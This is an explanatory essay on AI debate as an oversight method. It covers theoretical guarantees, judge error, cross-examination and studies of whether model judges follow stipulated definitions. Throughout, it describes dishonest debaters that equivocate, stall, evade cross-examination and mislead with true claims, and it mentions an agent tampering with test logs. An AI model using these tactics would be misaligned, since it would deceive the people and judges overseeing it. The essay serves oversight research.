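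Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, an honest Alice wins more than half the time against any Bob if the correct answer is yes. If the correct answer is no, any Alice wins less than half the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make an error as unlikely as desired. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

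But the guarantee covers the reasoning from *O*'s answers to the verdict, not the truth of those answers. Suppose all the human reviewers would misread a clause as allowing refunds. "The contract allows refunds" is then correct in the theorem's sense, and a debater who denies it will lose, even if a court would agree with her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the debaters to predict during training what human raters would answer, so honesty in this model means honesty about what the raters would conclude.

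The oracle is also why the theory needs two debaters. By another theorem, a single powerful prover can convince a sceptical verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem, but this fails when the computation queries a black box such as *O*. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the output depends on every one of *O*'s answers being right, the verifier may have to check them all. In a debate, the opponent can point to a wrong answer, so the verifier only has to check that one.

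The debate theorem, by contrast, holds for every possible *O*, including one that is always wrong about contracts. Theorists need this generality because they can't describe human judgment mathematically, but it also means the theorem can't show that people's answers are true. In a 2025 post, Irving stated the missing premise that running *M* in full would give a safe answer. Debate is just a more efficient way of finding out what *M* would output.

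### Where the three kinds of claim fit

None of these works classifies the questions put to the oracle by type. The table below is one interpretation of the model and not part of the theory.

| Kind of claim | Place in the model | Does the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | In *M*, if the parties agree on it beforehand; otherwise a question for *O* | It covers what follows from the definition, whoever chose it |
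| Conditional | A computation that starts from the supposed situation | Yes, except for steps that need *O* |
| Empirical | A question for *O* | No, it takes the answer as given |

For definitional claims, taking the judge's answer as given may do little harm. If the judge has the authority to rule that a test interrupted by a full disk counts as a failure, the ruling makes it one. The danger is that *O*, which in the basic model always gives the same answer to the same question, could still give contradictory answers to "Did the program fail test 12?" and "Does a full disk count as a failure?" In their experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano gave such questions to a separate "question-definer", who explained what the original problem meant without seeing the debate. This should make it harder for a debater to get a definition that favours one side.

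The halving method suits the conditional claim "If run without network access, the program would leak nothing" very well, because the supposed situation is the starting state and the program's code supplies the rule that each step needs. No code determines what would follow in "If the program had leaked records, the client would have noticed". *O* has to supply a judgment of what the client's staff would do, so the guarantee covers much less of the argument.

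For the claim "The program passed 38 of the 40 tests", the guarantee covers the addition but not the accuracy of the log entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow *O* to include search results and readings from cameras and sensors as well as human opinions. But if the agent has tampered with the log, the debaters will be adding up false entries, even if they make no mistakes themselves.

A single argument can contain all three kinds of claim. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a research agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and the parties accept this claim if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support the assumption. Whether a particular paper is correct and supports it is an empirical question for people to answer, and the theorem covers counting the papers. The rule for accepting the claim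 could be definitional or conditional. As a stipulation of what "justified" means, it needs no defence. But someone who already uses the word will probably read it as a conditional claim, that if most papers support an assumption then it is justified, which could be false. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify such a rule, and verifying this one may be harder than counting the papers.

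### Reasoning and patterns

Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that people know things in broadly two ways, either by reasoning step by step, as in logic or computation, or by learning patterns from data and generalising from them. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one approach to a new problem is cleaner than another, and may be right to be 90% confident in her answer, without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. In the comments on their post, Barnes and Christiano add that debate probably doesn't work very well for this kind of knowledge, which is learned from patterns.

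This division doesn't match the one between conditional and empirical claims. The OpenAI team's debates used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, including one about whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Anyone with a glass of water can observe what happens, but a debater can also work it out from the principles of floating. Conversely, a programmer's hunch that a program would leak if many people used it at once is conditional, but it comes from experience.

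In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a question about slinkies, the coiled springs that children send down stairs. Videos showed beyond doubt what a slinky does, but the debaters and experimenters couldn't find a convincing explanation of why. The team decided to avoid such questions. They wanted puzzles that debaters could answer because they understood them, and they neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater can offer evidence but no explanation.

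In the oracle model, though, the slinky question is easy, because a debater can show the judge the video and the judge can say what happened. Debate adds little in that case, so the question would have been a poor test of it, but this doesn't mean debates can't handle observations. Knowledge from patterns is a bigger problem. A model may have learned from millions of programs that code in a certain style tends to leak, but no single observation it could show the judge would establish this. It could point to its record of successful predictions, but the judge would then have to decide how far that record applies to the new program. Barnes and Christiano thought this kind of knowledge would need other methods, which aim to make a model's generalisations trustworthy without verifying each one in a debate.

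### Debates made only of observations

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the opposite extreme, in which debaters can only report observations. In their "feature debates", the world is a list of features, and the question asks for the value of some function *f* of these features. Each debater gives a number between 0 and 1 as an answer and then reveals *N* features, one at a time. The judge could check any feature, so Kovařík and Carey assume that nobody lies about one. The judge also starts with accurate probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly, ending with an estimate *f̂*. If Alice answers *a*₁ and Bob answers *a*₂, Alice's payoff is

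|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|,

so she gains by being closer to the judge's estimate than Bob is.

Honest answers win if *f* depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If *f* depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible.

To see why, suppose the question is whether the program passed all 40 tests. If it failed one, the critic needs only one turn to reveal this. If it passed them all but each debater has 30 turns, the defender can reveal only 30 passes while the critic talks about irrelevant features. A judge who thinks the program is equally likely to have passed or failed each unseen test will put the chance that it passed all 40 at (1/2)¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so the true answer loses. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair.

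Debate can also go wrong when the question is whether the number of passes is odd, because the same judge stays at 50% until the last test is known. A debater can also waste time by revealing something alarming that takes the opponent a turn to explain away. For example, the critic might reveal that the program writes to a removable drive, and the defender then has to reveal that the machine has no port for one. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether swapping the order of speaking makes a large difference to the payoffs. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well.

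Debates go better when the pieces of evidence are independent, because each one then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount and both sides do best to use their strongest evidence. Suppose a judge starts at even odds, the evidence for an answer would multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and the evidence against it would divide them by 4 and 2. With two turns each, the judge ends at 4 to 1, while all the evidence together would give 8 to 1, so the judge favors the right answer but less strongly than the full evidence supports. But if two pieces of evidence come from the same faulty log, this calculation counts the fault twice. The blog post *automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may fail on research tasks without clear criteria for success, partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

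The unfair question is much less of a problem if debaters can make general claims. For example, if Alice says the program passed all 40 tests, Bob has to name one it failed, and the judge looks up that test. Kovařík and Carey left such claims out of their model but thought they were critical to debate's success. Their results suggest that a judge with little time can settle an empirical question much more easily when the debaters also say what would follow from their observations.

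### A judge who is sometimes wrong

Kovařík and Carey left biased judges to future work. Irving, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, took up the problem in his 2025 post. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, but that nobody knows which questions those are.

In his protocol, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose a rule *R* that marks some questions, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. He can't mark too many:

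Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for a question *x* drawn from μ.

If Alice defends a falsehood by relying on the judge's mistakes, Bob can mark exactly the questions where those mistakes occur and correct the answers. But he can also replace right answers with wrong ones. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any such set of changes.

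Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. Alice can't show that the program passed all 40 tests by asking one question about each, because Bob needs to change only one answer to make the claim look false. If she asked 21 different questions about each test and accepted the majority answer, ten changes would not be enough to reverse any result. The protocol therefore protects the judge from false claims but also rejects some true ones, namely those that can be checked in only one way.

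Other theorists ask for similar robustness. Chen and colleagues can do without the second debater if a small fraction of wrong answers never changes the output, and they argue that an output means little if a few human errors could reverse it. Li and colleagues would let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile, for example because she says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a human checking one AI system's claims, includes limits on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Someone still has to supply these figures for each application.

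Irving himself worries most about the choice of μ, which could be the distribution of questions that people normally face or the distribution that trained debaters bring to the judge. These may be very different. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong about every question in a debate if the debaters have learned to ask only strange questions from that 1%. Developers can observe what trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume the judge's error rate on those questions.

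Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to online discussions of AI safety, asked how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's. He also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's changes. For example, if the debate is about whether one program ever stops, and μ covers all programs equally, the questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could change the answers to all of them.

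In reply to the question about experiments, Irving said that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, for instance by giving a team of experts more time, and can then compare these with the judge's ordinary answers. This seems reasonable for a test log or a piece of code, but less convincing for questions on which experts share the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving (2026), argues that alignment research involves many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", and it would show how much error the system can guard against while still making useful progress, not how much error the judge makes.

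In a related exchange, Dai was particularly concerned about philosophy, where people accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. He compared using human judgment there to building a debate system that answers every physics question with Newton's theory. Irving replied that physicists could see where Newton's theory began to fail long before they had relativity. He suggested that debaters might similarly persuade a judge that a question is beyond the judge's competence, even if they couldn't persuade the judge of the answer. Irving accepted that this works only if people can safely leave such questions open, which may not be possible when AI systems are competing.

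Another participant distinguished questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions, such as those of ethics, that have no correct answer until people deliberate and decide what they want. If that is right, the judge cannot be wrong about an ethical question before people have decided. The assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of these questions would then be meaningless, which is a deeper problem than ε being hard to measure.

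## What happens when a debater changes the meaning of a word?

Suppose the agent's program sends customer records to an outside server whenever it can reach one. The debater defending "The program is safe" argues in two steps:

1. The program is safe.
2. If the program is safe, it will not leak records on the client's machines.

The argument has the valid form "X; if X, then Y; so Y". But whether each step is true depends on what "safe" means, and the client's machines are online.

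| Meaning of "safe" | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks nothing when disconnected | True | False |
| Leaks nothing on any machine | False | True |

If "safe" has the same meaning in both steps, one of the steps is false. The argument looks sound only to someone who reads "safe" in the first sense in step 1 and in the second sense in step 2. The debater has equivocated by combining a true claim about the program with a true conditional whose antecedent is a different claim.

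A branching debate makes equivocation harder to catch because the judge decides the debate by looking closely at one step, and the debater can pick a meaning of the word that makes that step true. If the critic attacks step 1, the debater says that "safe" only ever referred to a disconnected machine. If the critic attacks step 2, the debater says that a safe program is obviously one that doesn't leak.

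### From Aristotle to the motte and bailey

Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations* lists equivocation as one of six fallacies that depend on language. One of his examples uses a Greek verb that can mean either "learn" or "understand". Pupils who know their letters understand what a teacher dictates, so a sophist could conclude that people learn what they already know.

In the *Topics*, Aristotle discusses contests in which one person asks questions and another has to answer without contradicting himself. He advises the answerer to point out a double meaning before agreeing to anything, because if he waits, nobody can tell whether he had noticed it at the time. AI debate has the same difficulty, since what a debater says after a challenge is poor evidence of what it meant before.

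Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) brought modern work on fallacies back to dialogue. Hamblin described games in which each speaker has a "commitment store", a public list of the statements they have accepted. He also suggested presuming that a word keeps its meaning until somebody objects, since nobody could argue if they had to prove this for every word. But the list doesn't show which sense of a word the speaker had in mind. Douglas Walton, who wrote a book about fallacies of ambiguity, treated an equivocal argument as several arguments that share the same words, much like the two rows in the table.

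Medieval disputants had a standard reply to such arguments, "distinguo" ("I distinguish"). Jim Mackenzie's *Distinguo* (1988) made this reply a formal move in a dialogue game. In *Don't Say That!* (2010), Jan Albert van Laar argued against banning ambiguous expressions, because people often can't tell in advance which ones will cause trouble. His rules let speakers criticise each other's wording and correct their own. Speakers can also dispute whether a criticism was worth making, which discourages nitpicking.

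Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst included a rule about language in pragma-dialectics, their theory of how people can resolve a disagreement reasonably. It forbids confusingly ambiguous wording and requires each side to interpret the other's words carefully, so a debater who pretends to misunderstand a clear question breaks it. But the rule is meant for people who want to resolve a disagreement, so an AI debater trained to win needs another reason to follow it.

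The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a related tactic, the motte and bailey, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). A speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one after the critic has left. The name comes from a type of medieval castle. The bold claim is like the bailey, a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend, and the modest claim is like the motte, a mound with a tower that is easy to defend but unpleasant to live in. For the agent's program, the bold claim is that it leaks nothing anywhere, and the modest one is that it leaks nothing when disconnected.

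### The OpenAI experiments

Barnes and colleagues ran into this tactic in the second half of 2019, when they had people play AI debaters. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a physics question, and the other defended a worse answer by whatever means worked. The judges knew much less physics than the debaters, and the team wanted them to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with each debate.

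At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of whatever they liked, and online workers read the results. The team then brought in better judges, who could question the debaters. The debates were still unreliable, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or steered the discussion away from their weak points. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the result would still hold if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand the question, and asked another one.

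The team responded with a stricter format. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four smaller claims, then objected to each other's arguments. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the last round decided the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

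Each argument, including the claim it supported, had to fit into 250 characters, or about 40 words, which left very little room to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. The format also separated a small piece of a longer argument from most of its context. As a result, the dishonest debater could claim to have meant whatever was most convenient in the current round.

The judge couldn't rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because with so little space the honest debater would be ambiguous too. Under the original debate proposal, a debater caught lying automatically loses. But Michael and colleagues point out that a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied. This is presumably even harder when the debater equivocates, because each statement is true in some sense.

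### The iceberg

In one physics problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

Some invented figures show the mistake. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so if the ice weighs 90 kilograms and the air weighs almost nothing, the iceberg displaces 90 litres. Suppose that 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of air are below the waterline at first. When the air escapes and water takes its place, the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline. The volume displaced by the ice alone has risen from 80 litres to 90, but the volume displaced by the ice and air together is still 90 litres, so nothing spills.

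"The iceberg's displacement increases" is therefore true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but then it doesn't imply that the water spills over. If "the iceberg" also includes the air, an increase would imply a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the objection.

The honest debater could reply that the original argument depended on the total displacement rising, while the opponent is now defending only a rise in the displacement of the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this reply didn't work reliably. For it to work, the judge had to remember how the phrase had been used in an earlier round and see why the difference mattered. This is an easy case, because most people understand volume, but even here there were other ambiguities. For example, "weight" could mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force left after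 subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air.

### Primes between 5 and 10

In another, simpler example from the team, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater claims there are five, arguing that there are three primes up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10.

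| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in this range? | Can one add the two counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Including 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 is in both |
| Not including 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |

The honest debater has to know which meaning the opponent intends before choosing what to attack. If the range includes 5, the count of two is correct and the mistake is in the addition. If it doesn't, the addition would be fine but the count is wrong. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent will claim to have meant the other range.

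### Cross-examination

The team's solution was cross-examination, which relies on something possible with an AI model but not with a person. It has four steps.

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy what the statement meant. The copy has seen nothing that happened after the statement, so it doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack.
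3. The copy answers. The opponent can put the same question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times.
4. The opponent decides which part of the argument to challenge, and can show the judge the question and one of the answers.

Questions and answers could each be up to 200 characters long. They took up none of the judge's time unless a debater quoted them.

In the primes example, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols >, < and =. The copy answers that the phrase means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then challenges the count, and the judge only has to see that 7 is the one prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have challenged the addition.

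In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks copies of the dishonest debater whether "displacement" includes the air or only the ice. If they say only the ice, the honest debater accepts that displacement increases but challenges the step from there to the spill. If they say it includes both, the honest debater challenges the claim that it increases, since the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. If the copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Even if the dishonest debater uses the word consistently, the argument has a flaw that the opponent can find.

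Barnes explained to Filan that, under this rule, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. She had first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began, but an opponent can take an argument in far too many directions for that to work. In a conversation with her, Chelsea Voss suggested instead asking a version of the debater without the later knowledge what the statement meant. A saved copy of the debater therefore serves as a kind of commitment store that nobody has to write out.

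Human debaters needed a substitute. One option was to go back to the original statement whenever an answer surprised the opponent, and replay the debate from there. This depended on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. Another was to give each debater a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement. In an early version, if Alice suspected Bob of changing his meaning, Bob's teammate answered the same question, and Alice's teammate had to guess which answer was whose. If the guess was correct, Alice's team won the debate. One commenter noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should make the accusation even if it was false. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version, in which the teammate just answers the question.

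### How cross-examination takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems. The halving method works only if the judge can read the midpoints, but if each state of the computation has billions of digits, Alice can only describe it vaguely.

In the first round, Bob can still work out which half to attack. One state follows from the starting point and another would lead to Alice's false result, so the two must differ in at least one digit. Bob asks Alice for that digit and chooses a half based on her answer. But after another round or two, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch may also be vague. Alice can then wait to see which half Bob attacks before choosing how to fill in the details, and she may have exponentially many ways to do so.

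To prevent this, the system saves a copy of Alice at the start. Bob can ask the copy for any digit of any state. The copy's most common answers to all such questions form a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes it down. Since Alice's result is false, this record must break the rules of the computation at some step. Bob is a copy of the same model, so he is supposed to know how the saved copy would answer and can steer the debate towards that step. Only a few digits matter there, and the judge can read them. If Alice gives the digits in the record, the judge sees the broken rule. If she changes one, Bob asks the saved copy for it, several times if necessary, and shows that she has contradicted herself.

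NEXP includes problems that a computer can solve in exponentially many steps. It also includes problems in which someone must first come up with an exponentially long solution, which a computer can then check in exponential time. For example, suppose a map has 2¹⁰⁰ towns and a short program computes which towns are neighbours. The problem is to decide whether someone can paint every town red, green or blue without giving two neighbours the same colour.

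Alice says that a correct colouring exists, but she can't write out the colours of all the towns. So Bob names two neighbouring towns and asks a different copy of Alice for the colour of each, and the judge checks that the colours differ. Alice can always pass if a correct colouring exists. If none exists, at least one pair of neighbours must match whatever colours her copies would give, and Bob names that pair. Copies that answered at random would eventually give two colours for the same town. The copies must not communicate, because a copy that heard both questions could always name two different colours.

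The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater can do only a polynomial amount of computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA. Roughly, these are the claims for which a debater could write out a proof of manageable length that a computer could check quickly using random choices. In practice, cross-examination probably lets a judge settle far fewer claims than all of those in NEXP.

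Cross-examination can still save the judge work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that without it, the judge's time grows with the amount of memory the computation uses, because the judge has to read the midpoints. With cross-examination, the time depends on the length of a single question to a human and the logarithm of the number of steps. In their protocol, Alice produces a record of the whole computation, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that part of the record.

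*Debate is efficient with your time* calls this kind of pointing "cross-examination". If Alice writes down the result of each of a million simple logical operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the operation that Bob disputes and 3 more to check it. No saved copy is needed, because Alice has already committed to her answers in writing. But this only works if we know beforehand exactly what she has to write down, and nobody could list every question that might come up about the word "safe".

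### Where cross-examination could fail

A copy can refuse to commit itself, for example by replying that the question is badly framed or that neither meaning is quite right. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question and, if this fails, showing the judge the evasive answers. A debater who wouldn't say whether a claim was true should also not be allowed to rely on it later. This seems sensible, but some questions really are badly framed, and a judge who doesn't understand the subject may not be able to tell an evasion from a fair complaint.

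Some concepts may be too complicated to define in a few short answers. In the computation, Bob can ask for one digit at a time, and each digit has a definite value, but a concept such as "the displacement due to the iceberg" can't be divided up this way. An answer can rule out one meaning and leave several others, and its own words may be ambiguous. The team described their argument that cross-examination would also work in these cases as "hand-wavy", and thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

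Repeated questioning can also hurt the honest debater. The rules let a debater ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. If an honest copy answers carelessly one time in twenty, there is about a 40% chance of at least one careless answer in ten. A dishonest debater could show the judge that answer and call it a contradiction. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer but would take more of the judge's time. A commenter on the team's post raised a similar problem for human teams, where two honest teammates may answer a question differently if it is obscure and irrelevant enough.

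Another commenter questioned the assumption that each debater knows what the other will say. Two copies of a model could spend their effort on different things, just as two equally good players given different puzzles would each think about their own. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their weights, perhaps as a single model with two outputs. Models from different companies couldn't do this.

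A dishonest debater does best if it agrees with its own saved copies but stays unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose if they choose different moves and cannot agree on a move in secret. The opponents can predict any move that a player's teammate can predict. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the players use, at least one player would do better by switching. If so, debaters in training might keep changing their behaviour without settling on honesty.

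### True claims that mislead

A debater can mislead without changing the meaning of any word. For example, the defender of the agent's program might say that it passed 38 tests, that both failures concerned the network, and that it leaks nothing when disconnected. These claims are all true, but the defender is using them to suggest that the client can safely install the program, which is false. In a branching debate, the honest debater has to choose one claim to dispute, and none of these three is wrong.

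Barnes and Christiano dealt with this through what they call meta-debate. Every round includes an extra question, roughly "Which answer looks better given everything the debaters have said in this round?" The honest debater can choose this question for the next round and explain that the client's machines are online. The debaters then argue about whether the claims support the conclusion.

Meta-debate also complements cross-examination. When a copy under cross-examination settles on the modest meaning of a word, the claim becomes true, and the honest debater can attack only the inference drawn from it. Meta-debate lets the honest debater make that inference the subject of a round.

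The extra question is which answer is better, not which is true, because the team had found that people can argue endlessly about whether a claim counts as true. "The King of France is bald" is a standard example, since France has no king. "Better" is also vague. The team also noticed that a dishonest debater could do well by choosing how to break a problem down and then filling in the parts with true statements. An honest debater who only attacked this argument seemed to do worse than one who also presented a positive case, so the rules required both sides to present one.

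### Has anyone tried this with AI debaters?

The 2019 evidence for cross-examination is informal. Barnes and colleagues report that it seemed to help in several examples, but don't compare judges' accuracy with and without it. They also used human debaters, who can't be copied.

Questioning a saved copy of a debater should be easy to try with language models because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, one can delete the earlier messages from the model's context and then question it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate at any point and ask it whether a proposition is true. The opponent's answer then counts in the main debate. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether questioning a saved copy stops AI debaters from equivocating. In February 2026,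 *Debate is efficient with your time* still listed testing its own protocols with real language models as an open problem.

The closest experiment may be in Giovannelli and Kent's *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026). Their AI agents keep numbered lists of their definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and give each item a strength between 0 and 1. Agents attack items on each other's lists, and another model decides whether each attack succeeds. No item can be stronger than the weakest item it depends on, so losing an argument about a definition can weaken every claim that depends on it. Suppose an agent has three claims of strength 0.8. The formula for the overall strength of its position multiplies their average by 3/4, giving 0.6. If all three claims depend on a definition that falls to 0.4, the overall strength falls to 0.3.

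This makes it easy to see when an agent changes a definition and what else has to change with it. But the agents answer challenges with full knowledge of the debate, so they can still choose the most convenient meaning. The strengths are also meant to work like degrees of belief, which makes little sense for a stipulated definition. The agents debated questions with no known correct answer, such as whether free will exists, and the other side won when the deciding model judged by ethical principles instead of logic. The experiment therefore can't show whether listing definitions helps a judge reach correct answers.

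Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning, which dealt with a different kind of shift in meaning. A truthful model that has to defend a false statement might interpret it in a way that makes it true. In one debate, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one was that the policy focused on exploratory research. A truthful model assigned the false statement could say that the government did fund some research, which its opponent would have no reason to deny.

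The rule required each debater to argue in line with a broader position. The one defending the false statement had to argue as though supersonic aircraft had never existed, and the other as though they had. Consultants had to follow the same rule, so the comparison between debate and consultancy doesn't show how much difference the rule made. Cross-examination probably wouldn't have solved the problem by itself, because a saved copy of the debater would have given the same harmless interpretation every time, leaving the judge to choose between two debaters who agreed.

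## Do judges keep to a stipulated definition?

If both debaters have agreed that "safe" means passing all 40 tests, and the program passed only 38, the judge should reject the claim "The program is safe". But the judge is used to "safe" meaning something like "unlikely to do harm", and one debater will argue throughout that the two failures are harmless. A judge who reverts to the usual meaning will give the wrong verdict, even if neither debater has changed the meaning of a word.

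The evidence on whether judges keep to a stipulated definition comes from simpler tasks, in which a model reads a definition and nobody argues about it. Keeping to the definition could be harder in a debate, because a skilled debater may encourage the judge to depart from it, or easier, because the opponent can point out the departure.

### Redefined constants

Xudong Shen devised an early test for *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger language models tended to do worse. The model reads "Redefine π as 462" and then has to answer whether the first digit of π is 4 or 3. The smallest model in every series scored above chance, but the largest scored at or below chance in over half of the series. The idea was that larger models are more confident of a word's usual meaning and so have more trouble overriding it.

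Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended the test to 15 constants and 19 models. They either gave a constant a new number or swapped it for another constant, for example by redefining π as Planck's constant. They called an answer "anchored" if it would have been right before the redefinition. On the hardest questions after the hardest swaps, the smallest Llama 3 model gave anchored answers 20% of the time, the middle one 33% and the largest 53%. The largest model's rate was 93% when the usual answer appeared among multiple-choice options. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think at length before answering hardly helped.

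However, some of the anchored answers may have been right. One of the hardest questions asks for the Earth's surface area after a redefinition of π. Using the symbol "π" for 500 does not change the Earth's size, so the usual answer is still correct. The answer would change only if the model had to suppose that circles were different, which would make the question conditional. The test therefore treats a stipulation as a supposition. On easier questions, such as "What is π multiplied by 3?", the largest Llama model never gave an anchored answer after the most extreme new numbers, and did so one time in 15 after the hardest swaps. Models also anchored less on redefined units, such as a minute of 100 seconds. Stringli and colleagues suggest that this is because calculations use the units' values less often, but it may also be because redefining a unit does change the answer.

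The best models have since almost solved the original test. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of 1,244 questions and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. The DeepSeek result may be the most relevant, because the judge in a debate is meant to be weaker than the debaters.

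### Judges with a false answer key

When a model grades answers against a key, "correct" is stipulated to mean "agrees with the key". Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 AI judges by replacing the right answer in the key with a wrong one. In one question about goalkeepers, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with someone who had never played football. The judge should then accept answers that name this person and reject answers that name Buffon.

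On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the correct answer key was replaced with a false one. Half of the answers matched the false key, so a judge could have scored 50% by rejecting every answer. The most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the key. Judges did much better when the replacement key agreed with what they already believed, which suggests that they understood the task but wouldn't follow a key they thought was wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any set of questions.

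Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its loss on the science questions from 22.0 to 17.8 points when the false answer was plausible, but increased it from 48.7 to 66.2 points when the false answer was random. The increase apparently occurred because reasoning gave the model more opportunity to use what it already knew. A firmer instruction to follow the key reduced the loss to 34.1 points. So a judge is probably more likely to abandon a definition that is far from ordinary usage, and asking it to explain its verdict may not help.

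### Familiar labels

"Toxic" resembles "safe" more than π does, because people disagree about where both words apply. "You are awful at this" may count as toxic under an online game's rules but not under a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on a protected group. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine mostly older models label messages from five collections, each with its own definition.

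Supplying the right definition raised average accuracy by only about two points. Across all prompts that added definitions or examples, models corrected 34.8% of the mistakes they had made without them. They corrected 20.8% of the mistakes they had made with more than 90% confidence. Models did better when their own explanation of a concept was close to the definition they had to apply.

But definitions did affect how the models applied labels. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from a different collection, the models applied the label too rarely if the definition was narrow and too often if it was broad. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had. A definition seems to make a model generally stricter or more lenient without making it much better at judging individual cases.

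Accuracy here was measured against human labels, and the people who assigned them may not have followed the definitions either. One of the wrong definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the right ones. Some of the models' "mistakes" may therefore have been correct applications of the definition. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, also found that models often relied on their own understanding of a label. This happened more on general tasks than on specialised ones, where definitions helped more.

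### When the judge doesn't see the definition

In a branching debate, the judge may see a leaf claim without the part of the contract that defines its words. Wu and Xiao give the example of an agreement that requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks". The reporting clause doesn't indicate that this word has a narrow meaning, but elsewhere the agreement limits it to the names in Exhibit A. When asked whether the distributor has to report misuse of a similar name that isn't in the exhibit, GPT-5.6-terra gave the wrong answer without the definition and the right one with it.

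Wu and Xiao tested this with four-option questions from commercial contracts, the manual of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and a vocabulary they invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. This table shows how often the models were wrong.

| Source of questions | Model | Errors without definition | Errors with definition |
|---|---|---|---|
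| Invented vocabulary | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.5% | 2.9% |
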